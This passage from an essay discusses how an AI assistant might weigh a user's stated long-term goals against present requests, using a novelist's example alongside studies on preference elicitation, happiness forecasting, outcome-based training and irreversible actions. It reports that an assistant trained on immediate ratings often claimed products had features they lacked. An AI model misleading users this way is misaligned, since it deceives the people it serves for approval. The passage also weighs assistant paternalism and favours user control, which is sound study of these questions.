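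### Helping people work out what they want

Asking again doesn't help someone who knows too little to answer. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, distinguish preferences by what a shopper needs in order to form them. A question is enough for her to set a price limit, but she may need to see examples to decide how a garment should look, and she may need an explanation to choose between viscose and lyocell.

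Researchers asked 25 people ten questions about a sweater they might buy, and nobody could answer all ten straight away. People who asked for examples went on to state a preference 85% of the time, and those who asked for an explanation did so 75% of the time. The researchers counted any preference people wrote down, so these figures show that help produces answers, but not whether the answers are good.

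The same paper introduces CoShop, a benchmark in which five AI models each had up to five turns to help simulated shoppers find clothes, films or books. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received all of a shopper's preferences at the start, but when it had to help the shopper develop them, the shopper chose the right item only 27.6% of the time. No model exceeded 56% in any category, and none brought out more than 54% of the shoppers' preferences. The models asked many questions and showed examples but didn't volunteer explanations. Part of this seems easy to fix, since one model's success rate rose from 36% to 46% when Saracay and colleagues replaced its descriptions of its examples with complete ones.

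For the novelist, the equivalent of an example might be a month of writing every weekend before she commits to years of it, and the equivalent of an explanation might be an account of what happens between a finished draft and a published book. CoShop can't show whether these would lead her to a better goal, because its simulated shoppers always have a right answer, an item that a real customer bought or rated highly. It also assumes that people never revise their preferences.

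*AcCoRD* (2026), another benchmark that includes shopping, simulates users who hold some preferences loosely and accept a second choice if the first is unavailable. An assistant could usefully record how firmly a person holds a goal and what they would accept instead. If the novelist would be nearly as happy with a book of short stories, she has much more room for climbing.

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested whether a dialogue about values helps a model predict people's judgements. In one study, 21 people judged whether a character in a simple farming game behaved respectfully. In another, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone. Participants first commented on a few examples. A language model then suggested which features they seemed to care about and which others they might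 consider, and they replied. A model given this conversation predicted their judgements of new cases with 68% accuracy for the game and 65% for the cars, compared with 59% and 53% for a version without the reflective dialogue.

Participants judged the new cases after the dialogue, and the model's suggestions had led some of them to change their idea of respect. Part of the improvement may therefore come from predicting views that the dialogue had helped to create. The same problem arises on a larger scale when an assistant influences a person's later goals. For the cars, a small neural network trained on 30 of each person's own judgements was more accurate than the dialogue, at 79%. But people don't decide 30 times whether to write a first novel, so an assistant has to rely more on conversation for goals of that kind.

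### Asking people who have already reached the goal

The novelist can learn how it feels to finish a book from people who have done it, but not from conversation with an assistant. In 2009, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested whether other people's reports are more useful than imagination. According to Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date with a particular man. Some saw his photograph and a personal profile. Others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him, which she had rated from 1 to 100, according to Time. The women who saw only the rating made much better predictions, yet both groups said they would rather have the photograph and profile next time.

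In a second experiment, people predicted how they would feel about negative feedback on their personality. Those who knew only how a stranger had reacted predicted more accurately than those who read the feedback itself. But according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, people are unlikely to take full advantage of such reports because they trust their own predictions more. Strangers' reports were as useful as friends', although people expected friends' to be better, according to a summary of the wider research project on Grantome, a database of research grants. The researchers also found that Koreans made too little use of other people's reports, so the habit is not only Western.

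People who know how others felt about something usually also know what it was. Walsh and Ayton (2009) studied this more realistic case in *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*. In their first study, they analysed answers from 591 people who imagined living with a medical condition for a year. One group read that ten patients rated their happiness at 6.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 9, but didn't learn what the condition was. A second group read only a description of kidney disease and dialysis, and a third read both. Predictions from the group with only the rating came closest to 6.5, and those from the group with only the description were furthest away. Even the first group expected to be less happy than the patients were. Most people seem to think they would react differently from others, and a vivid description strengthens that belief.

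The novelist can't forget what she knows about novels, so other writers' reports would probably help her less than they helped the speed daters. An assistant would also have to choose the right people to ask. Asking only writers who finished a book would leave out those who spent years on one and gave up. Suppose, for illustration, that finishers rate the experience 7 out of 10, quitters rate it 4, and 30% of those who start finish. Someone about to start should then expect 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.9, rather than the 7 that finishers alone would suggest.

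Such reports can enter the weighting rule as a third estimate, with each estimate weighted in proportion to 1 divided by its variance. With invented variances of 5 for the goal, 3 for the request and 7.5 for other people's reports, the weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The reports get the least weight because the novelist may differ from other writers. They also cover only how people felt, so they are of little use to someone who wants to write a good book whether or not it makes her happy.

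### Rating advice after its consequences

Developers could also reduce errors through how they train assistants. An assistant that learns from ratings given at the end of a conversation can raise its score by making people optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead collected ratings after simulating what the user does with the advice and how it turns out. During training, a larger language model simulated both the users and the outcomes.

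They then tested two versions of a shopping assistant with 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asked the assistant about products whose features were hidden. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and participants rated the assistant again. Buyers could also return the product.

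| Outcome | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate (returned the product) | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the outcome, so their immediate ratings showed very little of the difference between the two. The assistant trained on immediate ratings often claimed that a product had features it lacked.

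This is the strongest result for any of the remedies, but the task left out most of what makes life goals difficult. The researchers assigned the requirement, so nobody could want the wrong thing, and the outcome arrived within minutes. Liang and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant told the user. But if the simulation wrongly predicts that finishing a novel makes people happy for years, the assistant will still learn to protect that goal. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer, multi-stage situations would need a more adaptive simulation.

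Following real users over time would avoid the simulation. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call for researchers to track how users and their goals change over long periods. The controlled trials they describe lasted three to twelve weeks. They warn that participants drop out of long studies, and that people who know researchers are recording their conversations may behave differently. Advice on a decade-long goal is also hard to evaluate because the provider will have replaced the model many times before anyone can tell whether the advice was good.

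### Letting stored goals expire

Goals also go out of date. If the variance of the novelist's goal rises steadily from 1 to 5 over three years, and the request's variance stays at 3, the best weight for the goal falls from 0.75 to 0.56 after one year, 0.45 after two and 0.375 after three. With the scores from the calendar example, refusing to clear her weekends is the best action for only about the first five weeks, after which moving the writing to weekday mornings scores higher.

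Lowering a goal's weight gradually as it ages makes more sense than giving it a fixed expiry date, because a goal doesn't suddenly become unreliable at a certain age. The Berkeley students' goals changed quickly during college and much more slowly afterwards, which suggests that the variance should rise fast at first and then level off. A new child or a move abroad would be a reason to lower the weight at once.

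A review can restore a goal's weight if she still holds it, but a question like "Do you still want to finish your novel?" encourages her to say yes. The assistant could first ask what she wants from the next few years, before showing her what she said earlier. It should also ask at a quiet time, because if it asks only when she tries to skip a session, it will collect her views when the effort looks largest. This case for expiry and review relies on evidence about how people's goals change, not on a trial of an assistant that worked this way.

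### Steps that are hard to undo

Errors matter more when nobody can reverse them. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a probability p that a step is what the person will want later. Taking the step gains her G if it is right and costs her L if it is wrong, compared with waiting. On average she benefits only if

p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (G + L)

If the novelist asks the assistant at midnight to delete her manuscript, G might be 1, for the relief of being rid of it, and L might be 10. The assistant would need to be more than 91% sure. If it moves the files to an archive instead, L might be 0.5, and the assistant would need to be only about 33% sure. Archiving gives her nearly everything she asked for, so it is a better response than deleting the book or arguing about it.

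The same caution applies to steps that serve a goal. If she asks for help resigning from her job so that she can write full time, the request fits her stated goal, but the resignation may be hard to undo. Delay can also have irreversible effects, because the climbing course might fill up while the assistant waits for her to sleep on it. The formula is ordinary decision theory, but it doesn't show how well people would tolerate an assistant that applied it. If the assistant asked for confirmation too often, people would learn to click yes without reading.

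### Paternalism and mere compliance

The weighting rule is somewhat insulting, because after the novelist has decided how to spend her Saturdays, her assistant estimates how wrong she is. Critics can call this paternalism even if the estimate is correct, because people are entitled to make their own mistakes in matters that mainly concern themselves.

A defender can partly answer the objection by saying that the goal is hers as well, so the assistant isn't imposing anyone else's values. But someone at the provider decided how much to trust her stated goal, and the same choice would affect every other user. A person's earlier statement also doesn't gain authority over her merely by being more accurate. Even if a friend could predict her happiness better than she can, he wouldn't be entitled to run her calendar.

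A better reply is to limit what the goal's weight controls. It can guide what the assistant mentions, which alternatives it looks for and when it asks for confirmation, but the user's confirmed decision settles what the assistant does. The user can also ask the assistant to hold her to a plan for a fixed period, as some bank customers did with their savings. A wrong weight then mostly leads to a bad suggestion rather than a refusal, provided users also choose the assistant's role and can overrule it.

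Suggestions still influence people. Most of the writers who received an AI version of their political opinions left it unchanged, and employees often stay with whatever pension default they are given. If the assistant reminded the novelist of her book every time she opened her calendar, it could wear her down without refusing anything. The assistant should therefore raise the goal only once for each real conflict, quote what she said and when, and always include the option she asked for. She should also be able to see that the goal is influencing its suggestions and turn that influence off.

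An assistant that always leaves the final decision to the user can still help with her long-term goal, though people who want more weight on the long term may object that it is merely compliant. Her choice depends partly on what she knows and which options she has. Without the goal, the assistant would have no reason to look for free weekday mornings, and she might not think of them herself. She might also not realise that the course clashes with the last month before a submission deadline.

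Pleasing someone also differs from doing what she asks. The shopping assistant trained on immediate ratings pleased its customers by saying that products met their requirements, and most of the buyers later wanted to return them. An assistant that faces ten rounds of argument can carry out the user's decision without agreeing that her shortcut will work. Users who want an assistant to act differently when they insist may still want it to keep its honest opinion unless they give it a reason to change it.

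### The novelist's weekends

When the novelist asks to clear her weekends for climbing, her goal is three years old. She is asking about weekends from next month onward, so present bias explains little of the request, and she isn't upset or exhausted. The request looks more like a change of mind, or a reasonable exception, than a lapse. With the invented variances, the goal weight in this situation is 0.23, and clearing the weekends scores highest.

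Her assistant should still mention the book before it acts. It could tell her that three years ago she said she wanted to finish a novel by forty, that the course would take most of her writing time, and that her weekday mornings are free before nine. If the fee is not refundable, it could also ask whether she wants to try a single session first. If she replies that she just wants the course, the assistant should book it and clear the weekends. It can keep the old schedule so she can restore it, and wait until the course ends to ask what she wants from the next year.

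If she asks at nine on a Saturday morning to cancel that day's writing, the assistant should give her goal more weight, because present bias is a more likely explanation for the request. The assistant would have more reason to suggest that she write for half an hour and then decide. If she says no, it should cancel the session. If she keeps making the plan on Wednesdays and cancelling on Saturdays, it could show her the pattern on a Wednesday and ask whether she wants help keeping to the plan or a different plan.
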